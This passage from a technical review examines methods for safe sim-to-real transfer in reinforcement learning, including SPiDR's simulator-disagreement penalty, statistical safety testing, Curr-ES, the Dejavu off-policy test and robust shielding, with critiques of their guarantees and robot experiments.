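The safety theorem assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the true discrepancy requires at every state and action. It does not prove that $\lambda v$ is that large, and in their slides, As and colleagues call disagreement between simulators "a good heuristic".

They do prove a second theorem that connects the two. With a chosen level of confidence,

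$$\max_\xi W_\xi(s,a) \;\le\; K_1\, v(s,a) + K_2\,\varepsilon + R_n.$$

Here $K_1$ and $K_2$ are constants, and $R_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The number $\varepsilon$ bounds the KL divergence of the real system, and of each simulator, from the mixture of all simulators. Adding simulators shrinks $R_n$ but leaves $K_2\varepsilon$ unchanged.

SPiDR's penalty contains only the variance term, so $\lambda$ has to be large enough to cover the other terms too. This is possible only if the variance never gets close to zero, so the theorem assumes that it doesn't. As and colleagues consider the assumption mild because real systems are noisy. But the variance comes from the simulators, and in one of their tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart, the only physical parameter they randomized was the motor's strength. When the motor is off, its strength makes no difference,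 so all the simulators predict the same next state and the variance is zero.

The limit on KL divergence is a strong condition too. A single physics simulator normally puts all its probability on one next state. If friction varies continuously across the simulators, that exact state has probability zero under the mixture, so the KL divergence between the simulator and the mixture is infinite. The simulators would need some randomness to satisfy the limit.

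The sampling error also grows with the number of states. The Wasserstein distance can't exceed the largest distance between any two states, but for a problem with 1,000 states and 95% confidence, the proof needs about 37,000 simulators to bring even the main part of $R_n$ below that limit. Robots have a continuum of states, so the theorem explains the idea behind the penalty but can't be used to set $\lambda$ for them.

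Even the original bound does not strictly apply to some robot tasks, because it assumes that the future cost changes gradually from state to state. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a joint crosses a limit usually makes the future cost jump there too, so no finite $L$ can bound how fast it changes.

The three-state example shows how much can depend on the weight. Its simulators are identical, so the variance comes only from chance in the transitions, not from disagreement between simulators. The variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for $a_1$ and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for $a_2$, so the safe action, $a_2$, gets the larger penalty. With a weight of 3.6, $a_2$ has a penalized cost of exactly 5.4 and training chooses it. With a weight of 3, training chooses $a_1$ about 17% of the time, which raises the real cost to about 5.56. With any weight above 3.6, no policy meets the budget. Most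 problems have more room than this one, where even the safe action uses the whole budget.

### Physics that no simulator contains

SPiDR penalizes disagreement among simulators, so it can miss errors they all share. If every version of a simulator models the floor as dry, they will all predict the same firm step onto a wet tile, and SPiDR will add no penalty for it. A larger $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the disagreement it multiplies is zero.

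Domain randomization has the same limitation. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) says it is meant to make the training conditions broad enough to include the real world. But according to *Physical AI*, even a variant that adjusts its own ranges during training can adapt only the parameters someone chose to randomize. The survey concludes that engineers have to test transfer directly on the real system.

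SPiDR may still help with missing physics if the simulators' predictions happen to differ in the situations where the missing effect matters. Fast driving is a plausible case. Predictions from simulators with different throttle settings differ most when the car accelerates hard, so the penalty discourages hard acceleration. A slower car also skids less, even if no simulator models skidding. The wet tile has no such connection to a randomized parameter.

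### Six simulated tasks

To test the method under unexpected physics, As and colleagues trained policies in one set of simulators and evaluated them in another. In every task, the test simulators differed in some way that training had not covered.

| Task | Randomized in training | New in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | Motor strength | Pole length |
| Walk on two legs | Motor strength | Torso length |
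| Run on four legs | Strength of some motors | Torso density, friction, strength of another motor |
| Walk as a humanoid | Hip motor strength | Friction, knee motor strength |
| Reach goals among hazards (Safety Gym) | Motor strength | Mass, damping |
| Drive a race car around obstacles | Car parameters such as throttle | Tyre forces, detailed motor behaviour |

Across five training runs per task, SPiDR met the cost budget in all six tasks, while domain randomization and training in the default simulator alone both exceeded it in every task. RAMU, the risk-averse method that perturbs recorded next states, did about as well as SPiDR on the four walking, running and pole tasks.

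The race car task is the hardest test because the training and test simulators used different equations of motion. The training model ignored the interaction between the tyres and the ground. SPiDR was the only method to meet the budget with the more realistic model, and it also clearly outperformed RAMU. So SPiDR can help with physics missing from every training simulator, although no theorem covers this case.

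The pessimism reduced reward only slightly. In the humanoid, four-legged, two-legged and race car tasks, SPiDR's reward was competitive with the best that As and colleagues could achieve in the test environment itself.

They also checked whether the penalty was large enough to cover the error. In all six tasks, the average penalty under the trained policy was at least roughly as large as the difference between its training and test costs, and with the humanoid the two were almost equal. This supports the heuristic, but only on average over the states the policy visits, whereas the theorem requires a sufficient penalty in each state.

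A weight that works in one setting seems to work in similar settings, but not in other tasks. When As and colleagues varied the range of motor strengths in a pole-balancing task, a weight of 0.6 kept the policy safe at every range they tried, though it lowered the reward somewhat. The race car needed a weight of 45. Part of the difference comes from the units, since a speed in centimetres per second has 10,000 times the variance of the same speed in metres per second.

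### A race car and a walking robot

The hardware tests used a remote-controlled car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. Both robots were trained only in the simulator.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal without hitting tyres on the ground | Follow changing commands for speed and turning |
| Cost | Energy of the car when it hits an obstacle, plus 1 per step outside the arena | 1 per step with any joint in the outer quarter of its range |
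| Real trials | 5 | 10 |
| Domain randomization | Within budget in simulation, far over it in reality | Within budget in simulation, far over it in reality |
| SPiDR | Within budget | Within budget |

The cost for the Go1 is meant to limit large joint movements, because they can make the legs hit each other, which may damage the robot or cause a fall.

On the race car, SPiDR also did better at the task itself. Domain randomization produced faster policies that often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower policies stopped in time. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality. When PPO replaced SAC as the training algorithm on the Go1, SPiDR still stayed within the budget, while domain randomization again did so only in simulation.

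RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. However, As and colleagues used RAMU's default settings, and its standard version trains in a single simulator without domain randomization, so the comparison doesn't show that RAMU's treatment of risk is inferior. They suspect that the lack of domain randomization is the main reason for the falls and suggest that RAMU might transfer better with it, but nobody tested that combination on the robot.

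A simpler alternative for an engineer who distrusts the simulator is to train with a lower budget and hope that the margin covers the error. In the three-state example, a training budget of 4.5 would be enough to make domain randomization choose $a_2$. On the real race car, As and colleagues tried training budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the real cost, but not enough to make the car safe. With a budget of 0, the solver couldn't find a policy that met the constraint even in training.

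A lower budget requires the same caution in every state, including those where the simulators are accurate. SPiDR concentrates its penalty on uncertain states, which may explain its better result. But the experiment tested only two budgets and one solver, so another budget or solver might have worked.

### Choosing the weight on the real robot

The hardware results depended on $\lambda$, which simulation alone can't determine. To set it, As and colleagues first measure the typical variance during training and pick a range of $\lambda$ values that makes the penalty about as large as an ordinary cost, around 1 per step. They then test the largest value on the real robot and reduce it until the real cost comes close to the budget.

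This order makes sense because the first policy run on the robot is the most cautious. If it is safe, later trials only need to recover reward. But the rule for the starting range compares the penalty with the cost, not with the simulator's error, so it can't guarantee that the first policy is safe. Engineers can use their knowledge of the simulator's accuracy to start high enough, according to As and colleagues. Each later reduction is a new experiment on hardware, and it may exceed the budget.

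The procedure also weakens the claim of zero-shot safety, because the final weight is chosen using real data, even though the first deployment uses none. On the race car, the weight that combined safety with good performance was 45, the smallest of the four positive values tested (45, 55, 60 and 65). An engineer who must not tune on the real system would have to accept the performance of the first, more cautious weight.

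### What SPiDR adds to training time

The number of extra simulators per step, $n$, largely determines both SPiDR's safety and its running time. With $n = 1$, the variance is always zero and SPiDR reduces to domain randomization. When As and colleagues varied $n$ from 1 to 128 on the two-legged, four-legged and humanoid tasks, the policies stayed within budget on all three from $n = 8$ upwards. A larger $n$ had little effect on reward.

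Training time rose only slightly as $n$ increased to 32, but those runs used SAC and left the simulator mostly idle. PPO uses the simulator much more heavily, and $n = 8$ would multiply its simulator calls by nine. For the Go1, As and colleagues report roughly one hour of training per policy on a single RTX 4090, for both SAC and PPO. That figure is too rough to rule out a moderate overhead, but it suggests that SPiDR doesn't make PPO several times slower.

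SPiDR also adds little computation for policies that rely on cameras. It calculates the variance from the simulator's internal state, which the policy doesn't receive, so it doesn't need to render images for the extra next states. In a test with the pole on a cart, the policy took three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels as input. One million training steps took about 33 minutes with SPiDR and 30 minutes without it, and most of that time was spent computing updates for the critic rather than on simulation. The policy trained with SPiDR met its safety budget.

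Tuning takes longer than these figures because every candidate weight needs its own training run. Four weights at an hour each take four hours on one GPU. Unlike the outer search of EPIRC-PGS, these runs don't depend on one another, so four GPUs can finish them in one hour. The tests on the robot still have to happen one after another.

### How strong the evidence is

Five trials with a car and ten with a walking robot are limited evidence for a claim about safety. If one policy completes ten trials without a fall, its true rate of falling could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. As and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and ran several trials for each, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky policy. But all the trials used the same two robots, and the race car ran in an arena where motion-capture cameras tracked its position.

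No independent team appears to have repeated the robot trials. Later papers discuss SPiDR mainly as earlier work to improve on. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) reviews methods like SPiDR and counts it among those whose focus on the worst case can lead to overly conservative policies. The original experiments show only a small loss of reward, but the researchers had tuned the weights they used.

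Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the individual policy in its actual environment. The theorem does cover an individual policy if the penalty exceeds the simulator's true error, but an engineer without data from the real system cannot check whether it does.

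## Can safety be established after training instead?

A fast training method needs no guarantee of its own if engineers can establish safety afterwards. They can test the finished policy, block unsafe actions while it runs, or let it adapt to the real system. One clear advantage of testing over robust training is that the finished policy no longer changes, so its worst-case model stays the same and all the test runs can happen in parallel.

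### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose a run counts as a failure if the robot breaks a safety limit. If a policy fails in 1% of runs, the probability that $n$ independent runs contain no failure is $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

An engineer needs 299 runs without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that a policy is safe in at least 99% of runs. The 95% confidence means that a policy that fails in 1% or more of runs has less than a 5% chance of passing this test. At the same confidence level, a claim of 95% safety takes 59 runs without a failure, and a claim of 99.9% safety takes 2,995.

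To pass reliably, a policy must fail much less often than the claimed limit. One that fails in 0.5% of runs passes the 299-run test only 22% of the time, and one that fails in 0.1% passes 74% of the time. An engineer who decides in advance to allow one failure needs 473 runs.

In parallel simulation, 299 runs of 1,000 steps each take about three seconds at 100,000 steps per second. A robot that receives 50 commands per second needs 20 seconds per run, so the same test takes about 100 minutes of motion. The total rises to about 25 hours if resetting the robot brings each trial to five minutes, and every failure on the robot is a real accident.

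However, the simulated result applies only to the distribution the runs came from, and a million more runs would not include a floor more slippery than any the simulator can generate. Testing can also miss failures under rare conditions within the distribution. If polished floors make up 0.5% of the runs, a policy that always fails on them can still pass the test, and it will then fail every day in a building with polished floors.

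A stricter test requires the policy to pass separately in every model of a finite set, such as the 4,096 models made by setting each of 12 physical parameters to a low or high value. To keep the total chance of a wrong pass at 5%, each model needs 1,126 runs without a failure. Together the runs take about 13 hours at 100,000 steps per second, and adding GPUs shortens this almost proportionally. But the worst model may lie between the tested values, and finding it is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets.

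Testing whether a policy meets a cost budget requires a bound on its average cost. Counting failures doesn't test this directly, because a policy can incur some cost in most runs and still meet the budget.

### Testing until something passes

The calculation assumes one policy and one test. In practice, an engineer whose policy fails will retrain it and test again. Suppose 20 successive policies are all slightly too dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

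If an engineer trains the next policy on the scenarios that the last one failed, success on those scenarios no longer shows how the policy handles new ones. Each test therefore needs fresh scenarios, and the allowed chance of error has to cover all the tests together.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) presents Curr-ES, a method built around this cycle of testing and retraining. Curr-ES starts with a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable under a simplified model. It trains a neural network policy on scenarios from that region, then tests the policy on new random ones. If the policy fails, Curr-ES adds the failed scenarios to the training set, trains further and restarts the test from scratch. If the policy passes, Curr-ES enlarges the region in one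 direction and repeats the process. If it can't produce a passing policy for the enlarged region, it returns to the last policy that passed.

The final policy comes with a region and a statistical guarantee that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios from that region break a safety limit or earn less than a stated reward. By the calculation above, establishing this takes at least 459 runs without a failure. The scenarios vary the starting state, and the robust version, Curr-ES-R, also adds random noise to observations and actions.

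The 99% confidence applies to each test separately. Curcio and colleagues restart the test after every failure, which solves the problem of reused scenarios, but they describe no correction for the number of attempts. The chance that an unsafe policy passes in at least one attempt could therefore exceed 1%.

The experiments compared Curr-ES with several versions of SAC, all trained with domain randomization, on a pole on a cart and a simulated quadrotor. The table shows the share of scenarios with a safety violation in the initial region and in the enlarged one.

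| Method | Cart, initial | Cart, enlarged | Quadrotor, initial | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES and Curr-ES-R | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| SAC | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| SAC with a multiplier | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| SAC with a stability reward | 2.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| SAC added to a linear controller | 5.0% | 8.4% | 14.6% | 40.7% |

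The comparison is biased toward Curr-ES, which trained on its own failures until it passed this same test. It still shows that ordinary training with domain randomization often produces policies that would fail a test of a few hundred simulated runs.

The enlarged regions are 6.14 times the size of the initial one for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, both correspond to stretching the region by about 57% in each direction, and the quadrotor's ratio is larger because it has 12 state dimensions while the cart has four.

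### A verified policy that failed

On real hardware, Curr-ES-R settled the cart in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds from three starting positions, while the linear controller took at least 19 seconds. It also guided a real quadrotor through waypoints in fan-generated wind strong enough to make the linear controller fail. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because the verified scenarios didn't include the wind.

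Policies from the first stage of Curr-ES had also passed the statistical test, but only for the small initial region. In the deployment tests, the version trained without noise could not stabilize the pole, and neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator. The policies may have failed because they left the region they were verified for or because the physics differed, and the test's 99% confidence did not extend to either condition.

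Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready to deploy. This is plausible because a policy that recovers from more starting states should also recover from more disturbances. But they compared only early and late policies on two systems, and the late policies had also trained for longer.

Curr-ES replaces fast training with an evolution strategy, which tries many random variations of the network's weights and moves towards those that score best. On 1,000 processor cores, this took between 1.5 and 2.5 hours for the cart, 14 hours for the standard quadrotor policy and 32 hours for the robust one. The SAC policies took about 4 hours for the cart and 10 for the quadrotor on a single, faster core. Curr-ES runs in parallel, but it used more than 1,000 times as many core-hours for the quadrotor. An engineer could keep PPO and adopt only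 the testing step, which takes seconds. The total computation would then depend on how many times the policy fails the test and has to train again.

### Testing a policy without running it

Testing a new policy on the real system avoids the simulator's errors but normally means running a policy that may be unsafe. Tangri and Calliess propose avoiding this risk with Dejavu, a method that estimates the new policy's cost using data from a safe policy already in operation.

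Suppose the old policy takes a risky shortcut in 20% of runs, each shortcut costs 10, and the new policy would take it in 30%. Each shortcut run in the old data then counts $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$ times, so the estimated cost of the new policy is $0.2 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3$, which matches its true cost of $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. The costs come from the real system, so neither the calculation nor its guarantee depends on the simulator.

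Over a longer run, the ratios for successive actions multiply:

$$\hat{C} = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}\right) c_t.$$

The average of $\hat{C}$ over the old policy's runs equals the new policy's expected cost, apart from costs after the recording ends. This holds only if the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take. A deterministic controller therefore can't supply data for evaluating a different policy.

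### A test that allows repeated checks

An engineer would like to check the result as data arrive and stop as soon as it is good enough. With an ordinary test, each extra check is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass by luck. Dejavu uses a test based on betting instead. It starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the new policy's average cost is below the limit. After each run, the capital becomes

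$$K_n = K_{n-1}\bigl(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\bigr),$$

where $Y_n$ is the run's estimated cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $m$ is the cost limit on the same scale, and $\lambda_n$ is the size of the bet. With $m = 0.2$ and a bet of 0.5, a run without cost multiplies the capital by 1.1, and a run with a scaled cost of 0.6 multiplies it by 0.8.

If the policy exceeds the limit, the capital can't grow on average, and it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An engineer can therefore check after every run and approve the policy when the capital reaches 20, and an unsafe policy will have at most a 5% chance of being approved. In this example, 32 runs without cost are enough.

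Repeated policy updates need a further correction. If every update has a 5% allowance for error, the allowances add up to 100% after 20 updates, and the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Dejavu divides a fixed total into shrinking parts (one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on) that never add up to more than the total. It also passes the unused allowance from a successful test on to later tests. In the experiments, the total was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was already unsafe. The probability that any policy deployed over the system's lifetime exceeds the cost limit is therefore at most 10%, however many updates there are.

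### What lifetime validity costs

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that drives between hazards, and a small grid with icy tiles. They used a second simulator with different physics in place of the real system. The running robot's motors, for instance, were 10% to 30% stronger there than in training.

Across 20 training runs per task, the share of Dejavu runs with an unsafe deployment stayed within the allowed limit. Dejavu also earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement, an earlier testing method, was safe but barely improved its policies. CPO, trained directly on the stand-in for the real system, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

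SPiDR, which adds safety during training, also stayed safe on all three tasks. It used no real data in the reported runs and earned less reward than Dejavu. But its penalty weight came from trials on the stand-in for the real system, and the comparison excludes the data from those trials.

For the running robot, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps from the stand-in system. A single robot at 50 steps per second would need 53 hours of continuous operation to collect them. A company with 100 robots already at work could do so in about half an hour of ordinary operation, but the method is impractical for a laboratory with one robot and no safe policy to start from.

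The experiments also didn't fully meet the conditions of the proof. Products of many ratios can become huge, so Dejavu cuts them off at about 2.7, but the proof assumes that no product exceeds the cutoff. When one does, the cost estimate becomes too low, which can let an unsafe policy pass. The table shows how much of the total weight remained after the cutoff, and its last column shows how large the underestimate could be if the cutoff removed the same share at every step and every step had the maximum cost.

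| Task | Cost limit | Weight remaining | Largest possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 5 | 80% | about 20 |
| Driving between hazards | 8 | 92% | about 8 |
| Icy grid | 1.4 | 98% | about 1.3 |

The true underestimates are probably much smaller, because most steps have no cost. But for the first two tasks, the formal bound allows an error at least as large as the limit, so the evidence that they are safe comes from experiments rather than the theorem. Dejavu reduces the problem by training each new policy to stay close to the old one, which also slows improvement.

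Policies near the cost limit are the hardest to approve. When noise dominates, a policy half as far from the limit needs about four times as many runs, and a policy exactly at the limit can't reliably pass with any amount of data. The best policy in a constrained problem is often exactly at the limit, so Dejavu has to use a somewhat safer policy with less reward.

The guarantee also assumes that runs are independent and that the physics stay the same. A worn motor or a new floor changes the physics, so the data no longer describe the current system. Tangri and Calliess leave continuous operation and changing dynamics to future work.

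### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that restricts a running policy to actions that keep the risk below a limit, whatever the policy has learned. Most shields require the system's exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that works with an uncertainty set instead.

The method samples each action in each state many times and calculates a confidence interval for every transition probability. Robust value iteration then finds the lowest worst-case probability of a violation from each state. This is tractable because the intervals are separate for each state and action.

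At run time, the shield keeps track of how much risk the policy may still take. Suppose the remaining allowance is a 5% chance of a violation. In the worst case, driving fast leads to a violation with probability 8% and driving slowly with probability 2%. If the policy drives fast with probability $q$, the shield requires

$$0.08\,q + 0.02\,(1-q) \le 0.05,$$

so $q$ can be at most 0.5. The shield also assigns a new allowance to each possible next state. If the next state turns out to be safer than expected, the policy can take more risk later.

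Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield meets the safety requirement, as long as the true probabilities lie within the intervals, which holds with 95% confidence in their experiments. They also prove that, under further conditions, the shield is close to the least restrictive one possible for that uncertainty set.

The method requires a table of states and enough samples to fill it. The experiments used from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. In a grid world with 225 positions and five actions, 20,000 samples per pair add up to 22.5 million. A fast simulator can produce them in minutes, but a real robot can't restart thousands of times from every state, including dangerous ones.

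With few samples, the shield can allow very few actions. Suppose the 5% chance of error is split across 100,000 transitions. A transition that never occurs in 10 samples could still have a probability as high as 78%, while after 10,000 samples the limit is about 0.15%. In one version of Pacman, the method could not build a shield from the smaller samples because no policy met the requirement under every plausible model.

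The number of states is manageable only if most details don't affect safety. In Pacman, there are up to $2^{28}$ coin configurations for each position of the player and the ghost. Since the coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the player, the shield omits them and needs only 4,624 states. For a walking robot, there is no obvious detail to omit, because the position and velocity of every joint can affect whether it falls.

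In the tests, the robust shields met the required safety probability, and their reward approached that of a shield with exact probabilities as the number of samples grew. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often violated the requirement with small and medium samples. But the evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds. Even 15 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 18%, so the tests can't confirm the 95% or 99% safety that two of the tasks required. Most of the other tasks required only 50%.

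The shield also has to run at every decision. It finds the worst-case distribution for the available actions, sorts the points at which next states reach their maximum allowance, and solves a small equation. These steps could run in batches on a GPU, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report no time per decision. They also used the shield during PPO training, so the policy learned to work within the shield's limits. Adding a shield to a finished policy instead would keep the safety guarantee, but the policy may perform badly when the shield keeps changing its actions.

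Shielding therefore moves the robust computation out of the training loop to a separate stage before training, and adds a small calculation to every decision. If the samples come from a simulator, shielding can't remove the sim-to-real gap, because the intervals contain the simulator's probabilities with 95% confidence and the real probabilities may lie outside them.

### Adapting on the real system

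Adaptation replaces some of the preparation before transfer with learning afterward. In *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*, Zubia et al. (2024) first train a policy, called the guide, in a controlled environment where safety violations do no harm. Disturbances alter the guide's actions during this training. The guide then teaches a second policy, the student, in the real environment, where the physics are unknown and violations matter.

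Disturbing a policy's actions during training adds little computation and can prepare the policy for some changes in physics, as an adversary that interfered with actions did in Queeney and Benosman's comparison. But disturbed actions can't imitate some changes, such as a wheel slipping sideways.

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, claim that transfer to environments with different safety-related dynamics is provably safe under an assumption they call mild. They also report that the resulting policies stayed safe after transfer in tests. Any such guarantee must limit how different the new environment can be, since no guide could keep the student safe in a sufficiently different one. The student also learns on the real system, which moves part of the training from fast simulation to slow hardware.

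A policy can also infer the current physics from recent experience. Han and Feng's 2026 method, for instance, combines learned descriptions of the environment with a policy that adapts to them. If the network's weights stay fixed on the robot, the inference is part of the policy, and an engineer can test the whole system with the same 299 runs. If the weights change, every update creates a new policy that the earlier test doesn't cover. A method like Dejavu can test each update but needs more real data each time.

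Adaptation also starts only after the policy has encountered the new conditions. A robot can learn from a small slip that a floor is slippery and then walk more carefully, but if the first slip makes it fall, the information comes too late. The policy therefore still has to be cautious enough to keep the robot upright during its first steps on an unfamiliar floor.
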